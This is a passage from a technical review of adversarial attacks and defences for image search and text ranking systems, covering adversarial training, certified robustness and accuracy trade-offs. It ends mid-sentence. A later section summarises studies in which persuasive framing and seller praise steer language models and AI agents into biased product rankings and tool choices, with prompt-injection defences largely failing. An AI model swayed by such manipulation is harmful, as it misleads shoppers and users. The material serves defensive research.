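Scores against targeted attacks can overstate robustness, because a model that resists being pushed into a randomly chosen wrong category may still be pushed into a closer one. Engstrom and colleagues make this criticism of logit pairing, and add that advice to evaluate with targeted attacks doesn't justify training on them or calling a defence secure because it resists them. The min-max objective requires training on the most harmful change, which an attacker who pursues one wrong category may miss by not exploring the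 others.

Still, the attacker's goal explains little of the failure here. Accuracy was 0.6% under the thorough targeted attack and 0.1% under the untargeted one, a difference of half a point. If the released model resembles the unreleased ones, almost all of the drop from 27.9% came from searching longer. The logit pairing case is therefore a much stronger warning about testing with short searches than about testing with targeted attacks. Rankings are a better example of the attacker's goal making a large difference.

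### Wide and narrow targets in a ranking

An attack on a classifier either produces the chosen category or doesn't, but an attack on a ranking can aim for anything from first place to any rise at all. For example, in a list of 1,001 items with scores spaced 0.001 apart from 0 to 1, the middle item scores 0.5. It needs a gain of just over 0.001 to rise one place and more than 0.491 to enter the top ten. If training cuts the largest possible gain from 0.6 to 0.1, the item can still climb about 100 places but can't reach the top ten. The attack's success rate for this item falls from 100% to zero if success means entering the top ten, but stays at 100% if success means any rise.

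When a study counts any rise in rank as a success, the target is so wide that the attack is almost untargeted, and the defence loses most of the advantage it has against targeted attacks. Liu and colleagues used this criterion when they measured a 36% attack success rate against their best defence for text rankers.

Attacks that push items down raise the same difficulty. Many studies of image search count an attack as successful if the correct image no longer ranks first. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) argues that the image may only have slipped to second or third, with little effect on the user. It therefore also reports how often the image drops out of the top five and the top ten.

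Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, measured how far a chosen image moves, which avoids the problem of picking a threshold. Their models rank candidates by distance d from the query, so to raise an altered candidate c′ for a set of queries Q, the attacker minimises

sum over q in Q and x in X of max( 0, d(q, c′) − d(q, x) )

where X is the set of all candidates. Each term becomes zero once c′ is closer to the query than x is, so a total of zero means first place for every query in Q. To lower a candidate, the attacker swaps the two distances. Attacks on the query use the same sums but move q instead of c. The search is projected gradient descent, and the result is a percentile, with 0 for the top of the list and 100 for the bottom.

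Zhou and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits show the effect of narrowing the target on undefended models. An attacker who could alter the query, with no other constraint, raised a random candidate from the 50th percentile to percentile 0.2, but the images that belonged at the top fell to percentile 33.6 on average. An attacker who wanted to go unnoticed would keep those images in place, so Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for disturbing the five most relevant results. As they increased its weight, the candidate reached only percentile 6.3, then 14.1 and finally 37.9, by which point the relevant results hardly moved.

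Raising a candidate is also harder when it must rise for several queries at once, because a point can't be close to two queries that are far apart. In their 2021 experiments on digits, Zhou and colleagues could raise a candidate to percentile 3.3 for one query but only to 15.9 for ten at once. This helps a shop defend its rankings, because a seller who edits a photo usually wants it to come up in many different searches. Lowering a candidate for ten queries was about as easy as for one, but those queries resembled each other because they all came from the candidate's close neighbours.

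### Training on displacement in any direction

Developers could defend an image search model by training it on simulated attacks, but the models of Zhou and colleagues collapsed when trained on the most harmful version of each image. The 2021 models use the triplet loss, which is the margin β plus the matching image's distance from the query minus the non-matching image's distance, or zero if the result is negative. Each image is represented by a point on a sphere of radius 1, so no distance exceeds 2, and β is 0.2. An attack that moves the matching image to the far side of the sphere and the non-matching image onto the query produces a loss of 2.2. Collapse could lower this to 0.2, because a collapsed model places every image at the same point. Attacks nearly this strong were realistic, since on bird photographs an attacker could move an image's point in an undefended model by an average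 of 1.76.

Zhou and colleagues also wanted a single defence for all four attacks, and their solution follows the argument about r closely. Raising and lowering a candidate require moves in different directions, but every attack has to move a point some distance. Their first defence, the embedding-shifted triplet, therefore simulates an attacker with no ranking goal at all. For each of the three images, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that moves the image's point as far as possible from where it was:

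δ = the permitted change that maximises d(x + δ, x)

The model then trains on the three displaced images with the usual triplet loss. This time training converged.

In the 2020 results, the defence worked well on digits. An attacker could push a candidate from percentile 2.1 down to 93.9 without the defence, but only to 7.0 with it. Recall@1 on unaltered images fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. eBay product photographs were much harder to protect. The defence reduced Recall@1 from 63.1% to 46.4%, and changes of just 1% of the brightness range still pushed a top candidate to percentile 66. Changes of 6% pushed it to 97, almost at the bottom of the ranking.

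By 2021 Zhou and colleagues had found two faults in the method. First, the displacement has no fixed direction. An image of a non-matching bird may land among images of a third species, and the triplet loss can then correct it in the wrong direction, and in a different direction in the next round. Second, displacement can make a useful example useless. Suppose the matching image is at distance 0.5 from the query and the non-matching one at 0.6. With β = 0.2 the loss is 0.1, so the model can learn from the pair. If the simulated attack happens to push the non-matching image out to 1.2, the loss is zero and the model learns nothing.

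Simple repairs helped. Leaving the query unaltered and displacing only the other two images reduced how far an attacker could push a top-ranked bird photograph down the ranking, from the 97.9th percentile to the 40.2nd. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, a larger margin β nearly doubled an overall robustness score.

Another variant reveals a gap in the argument about r. Zhou and colleagues added the size of the displacement to the loss as a penalty instead of training on displaced images. On the clothing pictures, this reduced the distance an attacker could move a point from 1.53 on the undefended model to 0.022. Yet attacks still pushed a top candidate to percentile 17.8, further than they did under another defence that allowed displacements of 0.45.

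Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model can reduce displacement by shrinking the whole space. If all points move ten times closer together, displacements become ten times smaller, but so do the gaps between candidates, so the attacker's task is unchanged. Their data fit this explanation. In a further test, an attacker altered a query to resemble a randomly chosen image and reached a cosine similarity of 0.964, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.27 on the sphere. Since the query could move by only 0.022, it must have been close to that image from the start. The limit r is therefore meaningful only relative to the distance the attacker has to cover, and a developer who reports displacement alone may be measuring only the scale of the space.

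### Pulling two images together

The second defence, the anti-collapse triplet, gives the simulated attacker a definite goal. One round goes as follows:

1. Take a query, a matching image and a non-matching image.
2. Search for permitted changes to the matching and the non-matching image that bring their two points as close together as possible.
3. Leave the query as it is, and compute the triplet loss with the two altered images.
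4. Update the model so that the matching image moves closer to the query and the non-matching one away from it.

The attack stops when the two points coincide, so collapse no longer lowers the loss. Because each image moves towards the other, the corrections also point in a consistent direction, and the attack makes easy pairs harder without making any pair impossible. To keep the two images apart in later rounds, the model must rely on features that small pixel changes can't imitate.

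Zhou and colleagues compared the two defences on five collections. The table gives three of them, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel for the photographs and 77/255 for the clothing. A candidate to be lowered starts in the top 1% of the list, and one to be raised starts at about the 50th percentile:

| Collection and defence | Recall@1, unaltered | Top candidate lowered to percentile | Random candidate raised to percentile |
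|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB), none | 53.9% | 100 | 0.0 |
| Birds, embedding-shifted | 8.5% | 97.9 | 2.7 |
| Birds, anti-collapse | 27.5% | 37.7 | 15.5 |
| Products (SOP), none | 62.9% | 99.3 | 0.1 |
| Products, embedding-shifted | 46.0% | 43.6 | 12.5 |
| Products, anti-collapse | 47.5% | 10.5 | 24.1 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), none | 87.6% | 95.0 | 1.0 |
| Clothing, embedding-shifted | 78.6% | 32.7 | 12.1 |
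| Clothing, anti-collapse | 79.4% | 11.3 | 34.7 |

The anti-collapse triplet was better in every column, and the same held for the digits and for a collection of car photographs. On the birds, the model trained with the embedding-shifted triplet lost five-sixths of its Recall@1, yet an attacker could still move a point by 1.58, so the defence hardly limited the attack. Adversarial training can greatly reduce clean accuracy and still fail to limit the attacker, so a loss of clean accuracy is no evidence that a defence is working.

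The anti-collapse triplet also lowered Recall@1, by 26 points on the birds, 15 on the products and 8 on the clothing, but by less than half a point on the digits. Zhou and colleagues link the larger losses to harder data. The model also had to rank bird species it had never seen in training, which may have added to the loss on that dataset.

Developers can recover some of this accuracy, but the model usually becomes easier to attack. On the birds, the choice of non-matching images for training made a large difference. With a selection rule that tends to pick images already far from the matching one, the anti-collapse triplet lost 14 points of Recall@1 instead of 26, but an attacker could push a top candidate to percentile 61.5 instead of 37.7. The simulated attack seldom brings together two images that start far apart, so the model gets less practice at resisting it. Replacing the multi-step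 search with a single step similarly raised Recall@1 from 27.5% to 31.4%, but let an attacker push the candidate down to percentile 70.

### What the defended models still allow

Percentiles make these defences look more effective than they would be for a shop owner. In a catalogue of 5,000 bird photographs, percentile 37.7 is about place 1,900. The defence keeps the photograph out of last place, but customers are unlikely to scroll that far, so an attacker who only wants to hide a competitor's item still succeeds. Even with changes of 2/255, a quarter as large, the photograph would end up at about place 270.

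The defence does much better against promotion. A seller who could once lift a random photograph to the top now gets it on average to percentile 15.5, or about place 775, where it earns nothing. Both attacks are targeted because they move a chosen item in a chosen direction, but the seller needs one of the few places at the top, while someone demoting a competitor's item can use almost any place in the list. How much protection training gives depends on how many places would suit the attacker, which the word "targeted" doesn't specify.

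In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the attacker alters the query so that the image originally ranked first drops out of the top four. The attack targets a specific image, but any rank from fifth down counts as success, and other images usually match the query nearly as well. Against the anti-collapse triplet, the attack succeeded in 99% of cases on the birds, 99.5% on the clothing and 85% on the products. Without that defence, it succeeded almost every time, except against the embedding-shifted triplet on the products, where it failed in about 4% of cases.

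Untargeted attacks also did a lot of damage. Zhou and colleagues moved each query's embedding as far as possible in any direction, then measured Recall@1, the share of queries whose first result is a match. On the bird images, Recall@1 fell from 27.5% to 11.1% with the anti-collapse triplet, and from 53.9% to zero with no defence. On the clothing images, it fell from 79.4% to 58.5%.

In the same test on the clothing data, undirected displacement left the embedding-shifted triplet model with a Recall@1 of 57.2%, almost as high as the anti-collapse model's, presumably because it had trained on this kind of displacement. When the attacker moved the query away from its matches and towards non-matching images, the embedding-shifted model dropped to 22.4%, while the anti-collapse model kept 66.2%. Training on a directed attack therefore protected against both kinds of attack, while training on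 undirected displacement protected mainly against that kind.

This result agrees with the one-step experiments on ImageNet, where targeted examples also trained the better networks. The two results don't show that developers should always train on targeted attacks, because the untargeted alternative had a specific defect in each case. It leaked the label on ImageNet, and it scattered points at random in image search. The anti-collapse attack also differs from the attacks in logit pairing, which aim at an arbitrary wrong answer. It attacks the distinction the ranking depends on, between an item that belongs near the query and one that doesn't, and so stays close to the most harmful change, which the min-max objective requires.

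### Robust image search since 2021

Later methods have refined the simulated attack. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), a paper on models that recognise places from photographs, summarises this research. One method, hardness manipulation, alters each training triplet until it reaches a chosen level of difficulty, which makes training more efficient. Another, CA-TRIDE, alters queries and candidates separately and adjusts the attack to how close the model is to collapse.

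According to the same summary, these methods still lose about 15 to 26 points of clean Recall@1 on the bird and product collections. The anti-collapse triplet lost 15 and 26 points on those collections in 2021, so the range gives little sign that later methods sacrifice much less clean accuracy for robustness. They also train small networks, and none starts from a strong existing retrieval model, although a company would probably want to start from one. The 2026 paper aims to fill that gap for place recognition and includes a safeguard against collapse.

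Models that begin with broad pretraining give more encouraging results. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) finds similar images using adversarially robust versions of CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. The attack is again undirected displacement, which requires no access to the images in the collection. On 15,000 photographs, the best robust model found neighbours about as good as those of DreamSim, an established similarity model. When query images were altered by up to 4/255 per pixel, it still returned images with the right content, while DreamSim did not. This suggests that the heavy losses on the birds may partly reflect small networks and little training data. But the results were judged by looking at examples, and the alterations were half as large as those in the 2021 tests.

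Developers who need a guarantee can use certified robustness, a proof that no permitted change can alter the output beyond a stated limit. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) pursues such a proof for image search, but only for the nearest neighbour, the item ranked first.

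## Which changes to an item should leave its rank alone

When developers give an altered item the original's label in adversarial training, they assume that no permitted change affects the item's relevance. Certified robustness depends on the same assumption, because a proof that no permitted change can move an item in the ranking is useful only if none of those changes should move it. How well the assumption holds depends on the kind of change.

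### Small changes to pixels

The assumption that an item's rank should stay the same looks safest when people can't see the change to its photograph. But developers have no formula for what people can see, so they limit the numerical size of the change instead. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show how this goes wrong by altering a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways. In one version a pineapple replaces the bird, and in the other, random noise that people can't see covers the whole picture. Both changes are the same size, measured as the straight-line distance between the lists of pixel values. A limit that permits the noise therefore also permits the pineapple, and a model that never changes its answer within the limit has to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

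A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place every picture closer to all pictures of the same thing than to any picture of something else. We could then recognise a new picture by copying the label of the nearest labelled one. By the same reasoning, a developer who could list exactly the changes that preserve relevance would already know how to judge relevance.

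Any practical limit on the changes that should leave an item's rank alone is approximate. If it is too tight, it leaves out harmless changes that an attacker can still use, and if it is too loose, it includes changes that should affect the rank.

### Models that ignore too much

Training with too loose a limit teaches the model to keep its answer when the correct answer has changed. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance and measured it on handwritten digits. For each digit, they found a picture of a different digit, shifted and rotated it to match the first as closely as possible, and altered the first to look more like it within the limit. Forty people labelled the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the brightness range, people agreed on a new label for 37 of 100 digits. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and people gave 88% of those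 a new label.

The team then tested the altered digits on a certified model, whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it give a wrong label. The proof was sound, but the model agreed with people on only 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones, about the same as a model that never changed its answer.

Adversarial training led to the same error. With changes limited to 0.3, people relabelled 21 of 100 automated examples. An undefended network agreed with them on a third of those, and a network trained with PGD at that limit agreed on none. The sample is small, but a trend across networks supports the result. Networks trained on larger changes agreed with people less often, and even those trained on changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced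 the problem but did not remove it. Zhou and colleagues allowed changes of about 0.3 on their clothing pictures, so some permitted changes may also have turned a picture into one of a different garment.

A text ranker could make the same mistake. If one number in a coffee machine's description changes, from "45 decibels" to "65 decibels", the machine is no longer a good answer to a search for a quiet one. But a model trained to ignore any change of up to 20 words would keep it at the same rank. A seller could exploit this by earning a high rank with one product and then swapping in another.

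### Synonyms that shift the meaning

To rule out such edits, researchers often restrict attackers to synonyms. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, give each word a list of permitted replacements. They build the lists from GloVe word vectors, which are close together for words that occur in similar contexts. Ideally, they say, a replacement leaves the meaning unchanged, but the lists can't guarantee this because opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" also occur in similar contexts. Small shifts in meaning can also add up, since the attacker is allowed to replace every word of a document at once.

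Even a close synonym can change a claim. If a seller changes "water-resistant watch" to "waterproof watch", the new text better matches what a swimmer wants. The watch should rise if the seller is correcting an understated description, but keep its old rank if it isn't waterproof. The edit is identical in both cases, so a label copied from the original must be wrong in one of them.

Changes in meaning matter less for items that are clearly irrelevant. Swapping synonyms won't turn a page about garden hoses into a good answer about watches, and the pairwise loss only requires the relevant item to stay ahead. The copied label is least reliable when two items are nearly equally relevant, because a small shift in meaning can then reverse their correct order. Developers can avoid many wrong labels by altering only items that are far from relevant, but the model then gets less training on pairs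 that are close in relevance.

### Authors who improve a page

Authors have edited pages to rank higher for as long as search engines have existed. Wu and colleagues follow the usual terminology, calling legitimate search engine optimisation "white hat" and illegitimate methods, such as web spam, "black hat". One reason the difference matters is that some manipulative methods risk giving users worse recommendations (*Bias Beware*, 2025).

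If the seller of a coffee machine measures its noise and adds the result to the page, the page answers a shopper's question about noise better and should rank higher. Developers who generate a similar edit for training but keep the old label teach the model to ignore information that the shopper needs.

The form of an edit often doesn't show whether it is an improvement or a manipulation. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, cite earlier work in which adding citations, quotations or statistics to a source raised its visibility in AI-generated answers by up to about 40%. They include these rewrites among the attacks they study, although a good editor might ask for the same additions. An added statistic improves a page if it is true and relevant, but a program that generates thousands of training examples doesn't check either.

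An item's old label is almost certainly still right after an edit that no honest author needs, such as pasting the query into an unrelated page. Persuasive writing is harder to classify because honest and dishonest sellers both use it.

### True descriptions written to persuade

*LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (2026), which Kumail Alhamoud of MIT presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces FramingBench, a test of how the framing of web articles affects language models' product rankings. For example, when a shopper asks an AI assistant for the best magnesium supplement, the assistant consults comparison articles whose writers use framing techniques to influence readers. FramingBench applies 19 influence techniques from research on communication and advertising to articles in 10 consumer domains, keeping the product specifications the same, and measures how the rankings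 of 7 language models change.

All seven models changed their rankings, including GPT-5.4 and a Claude Sonnet model. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases. Standard defences against prompt injection and adversarial attacks were largely ineffective, perhaps because they look for instructions or strange wording, and a well-written article contains neither. Cleaning up the document before the model ranks the products worked better, as did having users state their own criteria.

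Developers could apply adversarial training here by pairing articles that give the same specifications but frame them differently, and training the model to rank the products identically. That label would be correct only if specifications were all that mattered, and a buyer may also want the assistant to use a comparison article's report that a coffee machine is awkward to clean or feels flimsy. A model trained to rank on specifications alone would ignore these judgements along with the sales talk. User-stated criteria avoid part of the problem, because framing has less influence on the ranking when a shopper asks for, say, the quietest machine under 20 centimetres wide.

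Ignoring all of a seller's claims would not solve the problem either. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which fixed its hypotheses and analysis in advance, tested whether praise changes which tool an AI agent picks from a directory. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between paired listings that differed in one respect, such as added praise or an added specification that a user could verify. The agents gave verifiable claims no more weight than praise. When a listing combined praise with a numeric limit written out in prose, the agents became more likely to choose tools that couldn't do the job. A good defence would make a model respond less to praise and more to the limit, but training it to give a listing the same score with or without praise can only do the first.

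Yu and colleagues try to separate the two by asking whether a text informs or argues. In their defence, a language model scores each listing for five persuasive devices:

- appeals to authority;
- claims of popularity;
- scarcity or urgency;
- attacks on competitors;
- guided stories that end in a verdict.

The instructions include honest uses of each device, such as one safety certificate or a plain star rating, and these should score low. Two simpler filters check for unnatural text and inflated relevance. If the model or either filter flags a listing, the system moves it to the bottom.

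Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,152 attacks that added generated reasoning or reviews to a product listing or web passage. The defence caught 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. On a subset of 120 queries, it pushed 0.6% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 4.0 to 4.5% when the system paraphrased or shortened every listing. On web passages, it caught only half of the reasoning texts. It also missed rewrites that only sounded assertive, which is a concern because subtle framing may look much the same.

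The defence can also push a manipulated item below its original rank, whereas adversarial training is meant to restore that rank. Before the attacks, the target was in the top three for 16.5% of queries. With both attack and defence in place, that fell to 9.7% for reasoning texts and 3.6% for reviews, so some sellers lost a place they would have had without the added text. This penalty may deter manipulation, but it makes mistakes more harmful, and the model that scores the listings doesn't check whether their claims are true.

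### From examples to proofs

Even when the set of permitted changes is right, adversarial training covers only the changes that the search found, whereas certified robustness covers all of them. Wu and colleagues define certified robustness for rankings: a ranked list is certified top-K robust if no permitted change can move a document from below place K into the top K. They focus on the top K because users mostly click the top results, citing click-through rates of 36.4% for the first result and 2.2% for the tenth.

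Checking every version of a document is impossible. If each word of a 58-word passage has just one synonym, there are 2⁵⁸ versions, or about 290 quadrillion. Wu and colleagues avoid the search with randomised smoothing, which replaces the ranker's score with an average over random copies of the document. Their method, CertDR, has four steps:

1. Make random copies of the document, replacing each word independently with a word from a short list of its closest synonyms.
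2. Score every copy between 0 and 1 with the original ranker, and take the average as the document's smoothed score.
3. Calculate the most that an attacker could add to this average.
4. Certify the list if the gap between the documents at places K and K + 1 is larger than that gain.

The third step works because an attacker's document and the original share many random copies. When the attacker replaces "quiet" with "silent", the two words have overlapping synonym lists, so random replacement often produces the same text from either. Only copies that the original could not have produced can add to the score, and each scores at most 1. For each word that the attacker may replace, let o be the smallest share of its list that it has in common with the list of any of its synonyms. Then

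largest possible gain = 1 − (o₁ × o₂ × … × o_M)

where M is the number of words in the document. If two words have an overlap of 0.9 and the rest have no synonyms, so that their overlap is 1, the gain is at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A list whose tenth document scores 0.70 and whose eleventh scores 0.40 is then safe. With ten such words the limit rises to 0.65, and the same gap is far too small. CertDR uses the largest gain possible for any document below place K.

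The averages are estimated from 1,000 random copies, so the certificate includes an allowance for sampling error and holds with 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues tested 200 queries on each of two collections. With a BERT ranker, they could certify the top ten for 3.0% of queries on web documents (1,129 words on average) and 9.5% on passages (58 words on average). They could certify first place alone for 15.5% of queries on documents and 14.0% on passages.

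The defence considerably reduced ranking quality on the web documents, where mean reciprocal rank over the first ten places fell from 0.443 to 0.364. It fell to 0.226 when the ranker had not trained on randomly altered copies, because the ranker then had to score texts unlike any in its training data.

A certificate for the top ten also doesn't stop an attack from raising a document within the rest of the list, for example from place 80 to 11. Wu and colleagues counted any rise as a success, so a synonym attack still succeeded on 40% of the documents it altered in certified lists of web documents. The 40% probably comes from about six lists, because the method could certify so few.

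### Hiding words at random

CertDR only works if the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Liu and colleagues who trained rankers on synonym attacks, consider this unrealistic. In *RobustMask*, the attacker may replace up to R of a document's T words with any words, including misspellings.

RobustMask hides a random selection of words behind a mask marker, scores the text that remains, and repeats this many times to get an average. BERT suits the method because it originally learned language by predicting masked words. If the mask hides every word the attacker changed, the altered document and the original look identical to the ranker, so the attacker gains nothing. When k words stay visible, the chance that at least one changed word is among them is

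Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. In a 60-word passage with three changed words, Δ is 0.98 if the mask hides 30% of the words, 0.79 at 60% and 0.28 at 90%. More masking gives the attacker less influence, but it also leaves the ranker less to judge by. The attacker's gain is at most β × Δ, where β is the average score of the copies in which a changed word is visible. As with CertDR, the list is safe if the gap at place K is larger than the gain.

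The published theorem also multiplies this limit by 1/C(T, k), which appears to be a mistake because Δ already includes the probability of each mask. For example, suppose the attacker changes one word of a two-word text, the mask leaves one word visible, and the ranker gives 1 to the changed word and 0 to any other. The average score rises from 0 to 0.5, but the published formula limits the rise to 0.25.

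A second weakness is that Liu and colleagues estimate β by sampling which positions an attacker might change, without searching for the words that would score highest there. An attacker who finds such words could exceed the estimate. Earlier work on images set β to 1, which is safe but certifies less.

The certification figures are therefore better read as estimates than as proofs. Liu and colleagues report that RobustMask certifies the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, although the two methods permit different changes. They also report certifying more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their words. This last result is surprising because, if 18 words of a 60-word passage are changed and the mask hides 90% of the text, nine out of ten masked copies still show at least one changed word.

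The results against real attacks don't depend on the theorem. Liu and colleagues limited the attacks to 5% of the text and measured success for the top ten on a standard web-search collection. Their tables label the numbers as defence success, but their discussion treats them as attack success rates:

| BERT ranker | Query added to the text | Words substituted |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.9% | 78.6% |
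| 30% of words masked | 64.3% | 38.1% |
| 60% masked | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% masked | 11.9% | 23.8% |

At 30% and 60% masking, RobustMask lowered mean reciprocal rank on unaltered passages by at most 0.3 points, from 34.3, while CertDR lowered it to 31.9. But the ranker has to score many copies of each document, 50 to 200 in these tests. On another ranker, BGE, 90% masking reduced the success of every attack to zero. Attacks would also fail against a ranker that ignored the text, so this result needs to be reported with accuracy on unaltered passages at 90% masking.

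### Outside and inside the permitted set

Neither certificate limits what an attacker can gain from a change outside its permitted set. In CertDR, a replacement from outside the synonym lists may share no random copies with the original word. The overlap is then zero and the largest possible gain is 1, which is no limit. RobustMask allows any replacement word but assumes the text keeps its length. To test inserted text, Liu and colleagues put it at the start of a document and cut the same amount from the end, but a seller who adds a paragraph has no reason to cut anything.

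Both certificates also assume that the document at place K doesn't change, so they don't protect against a rival who damages a page in the top ten. They allow a page to move from eighth place to first, and they don't apply to new documents, such as the articles that promoted the invented wristband.

Widening the set of changes that should leave an item's rank alone covers more attacks but also more honest edits. If a RobustMask certificate really held for changes to 30% of the words, a writer whose 60-word passage ranked eleventh could replace any 18 words, even with the exact answer to the query, without reaching the top ten.

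## The cost in accuracy on unmanipulated data

Most searches in a shop involve no manipulated item, so a defence that makes the ranking slightly worse for everyone can do more harm than the attacks it stops. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unmanipulated data, but the size of the loss varies widely. In image search experiments by Zhou and colleagues, it halved Recall@1 on bird photographs and hardly changed it on handwritten digits. Researchers have traced the loss to the features a model uses, the amount of training data and the size of the model, and they disagree about whether it can be avoided.

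### Useful features that are easy to alter

For the scorer with one trainable weight, the seller's text was useful evidence but also a way to manipulate the ranking. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in some tasks no classifier, however complex, can be both highly accurate on unmanipulated data and robust to manipulation.

Their task has two labels, +1 and −1, and two kinds of features. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to flip it. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.04, each one has the same sign as the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all d features has a mean of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it almost never has the wrong sign.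 Ordinary training therefore relies on the average.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.08 can move the mean from 0.04 to −0.04, so the average almost always points to the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training leads a linear classifier to use the first feature instead. This lowers its accuracy on unmanipulated data from almost 100% to 95%, but raises its accuracy under attack from almost 0% to 95%.

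They also proved a limit for every possible classifier. If the first feature is correct with probability p, then

accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error rate

When the first feature matches the label in 95% of clean data (p = 0.95), a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. This is because the attacker can make an input look exactly like a clean input of the opposite label whose first feature is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of the clean data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four-fifths of them right, and it then gets the attacker's lookalikes wrong.

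More data can't help here, because the first feature remains wrong 5% of the time. In a shop, the first feature might be product data the shop has checked, and the weak features might be the words in the seller's description. If the checked data always identified the right product, the shop could ignore the description without losing accuracy.

Adversarial training can also improve accuracy on unmanipulated data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on only a few images, the adversarially trained networks were more accurate on unaltered images than the normally trained ones, especially on digits. The advantage shrank as they added training images and eventually became a loss. On the full datasets, the loss was greater when adversarial training used larger changes to the images.

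### Too little data or too small a model

In other tasks, a classifier could be both accurate and robust, but training doesn't find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes whose examples scatter around opposite points in a space with d dimensions. With suitable settings, a single labelled example is enough to classify new examples with at most 1% error. Keeping the error that low under attacks of a fixed size requires roughly √d times as many examples, whatever the learning method. For 10,000 dimensions, that is on the order of a hundred times as many, ignoring constants and a logarithmic term.

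Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, fits this result. The network classified almost all of its training images correctly even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one, so the lack of data mainly affected robustness.

Extra data may also recover clean accuracy. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels additional inputs and the robust model trains on these as well. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that this completely removes the trade-off for linear regression without noise. A search engine has plenty of unlabelled documents, so the method would be practical there, but the result may not hold for a neural ranker.

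The size of the model also affects how much accuracy is lost. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) constructs tasks in which a simple classifier can be accurate, but only a much more complex one can be both accurate and robust. Using only simple classifiers therefore forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that the task itself doesn't require. The small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD had the same limitation.

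*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the loss is avoidable for images. In four datasets, images from different classes are far enough apart that the permitted changes could never make them identical, so a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust. This is consistent with the proof by Tsipras and colleagues, in which the classes do overlap once the attacker has altered them.

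Text is probably closer to the overlapping case, because changing a single number in a description can make a product a bad answer to the query. Even if a good classifier exists for images, training may not find it. Tsipras and colleagues note that current models may still rely on easily altered features, and lose accuracy when training removes them.

### Natural error and boundary error

Developers who can't avoid the trade-off can at least choose where to stand on it. TRADES, the method that adds a penalty for changes in the output, starts from a division of the errors a classifier makes under attack:

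robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack, but that are close enough to the boundary between two categories for a permitted change to push them across.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* uses an invented example to show that the classifier with the lowest natural error can have the highest robust error. Points lie on a line, and their category alternates in stripes exactly as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. A developer who looked only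 at robust error would choose the second classifier, even though it is useless.

TRADES therefore gives the two errors separate terms in the loss, and the developer sets the weight of the robustness term. The team varied this weight on CIFAR-10:

| Weight of the robustness term | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

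Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18. Raising it again to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 6, as natural error rose from 13% to 18% and boundary error fell from 42% to 31%. On handwritten digits, the same range of weights reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

### The same division for a ranked list

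Liu and colleagues applied this division to rankings in perturbation-invariant adversarial training (PIAT), their method for training text rankers on synonym attacks. A document adds to the natural ranking error if the model ranks it wrongly on unaltered data. It adds to the boundary ranking error if its rank is correct but a permitted change could raise it. The robust ranking error is again the sum of the two.

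The boundary error is hard to train on because nobody knows the correct rank of most documents. Liu and colleagues replace it with a quantity that needs no relevance judgements, the share of documents whose rank an attacker can alter with a permitted change. This share is never smaller than the boundary error, since a document that an attacker lifts above its correct rank has changed rank. Reducing it therefore limits the boundary error.

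They also argue that the substitute is close to the real boundary error, because the difference between them can't exceed the natural ranking error. But this guarantees closeness only if the natural error is small. Their definition counts a document as an error even if it is only one place off, and rankers make many such errors. Their own BERT ranker had a clean MRR@10 of 0.38, so the relevant passage missed first place for at least 60% of queries. The theory explains why the penalty might work, but the evidence for PIAT comes from the experiments.

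The loss has two terms:

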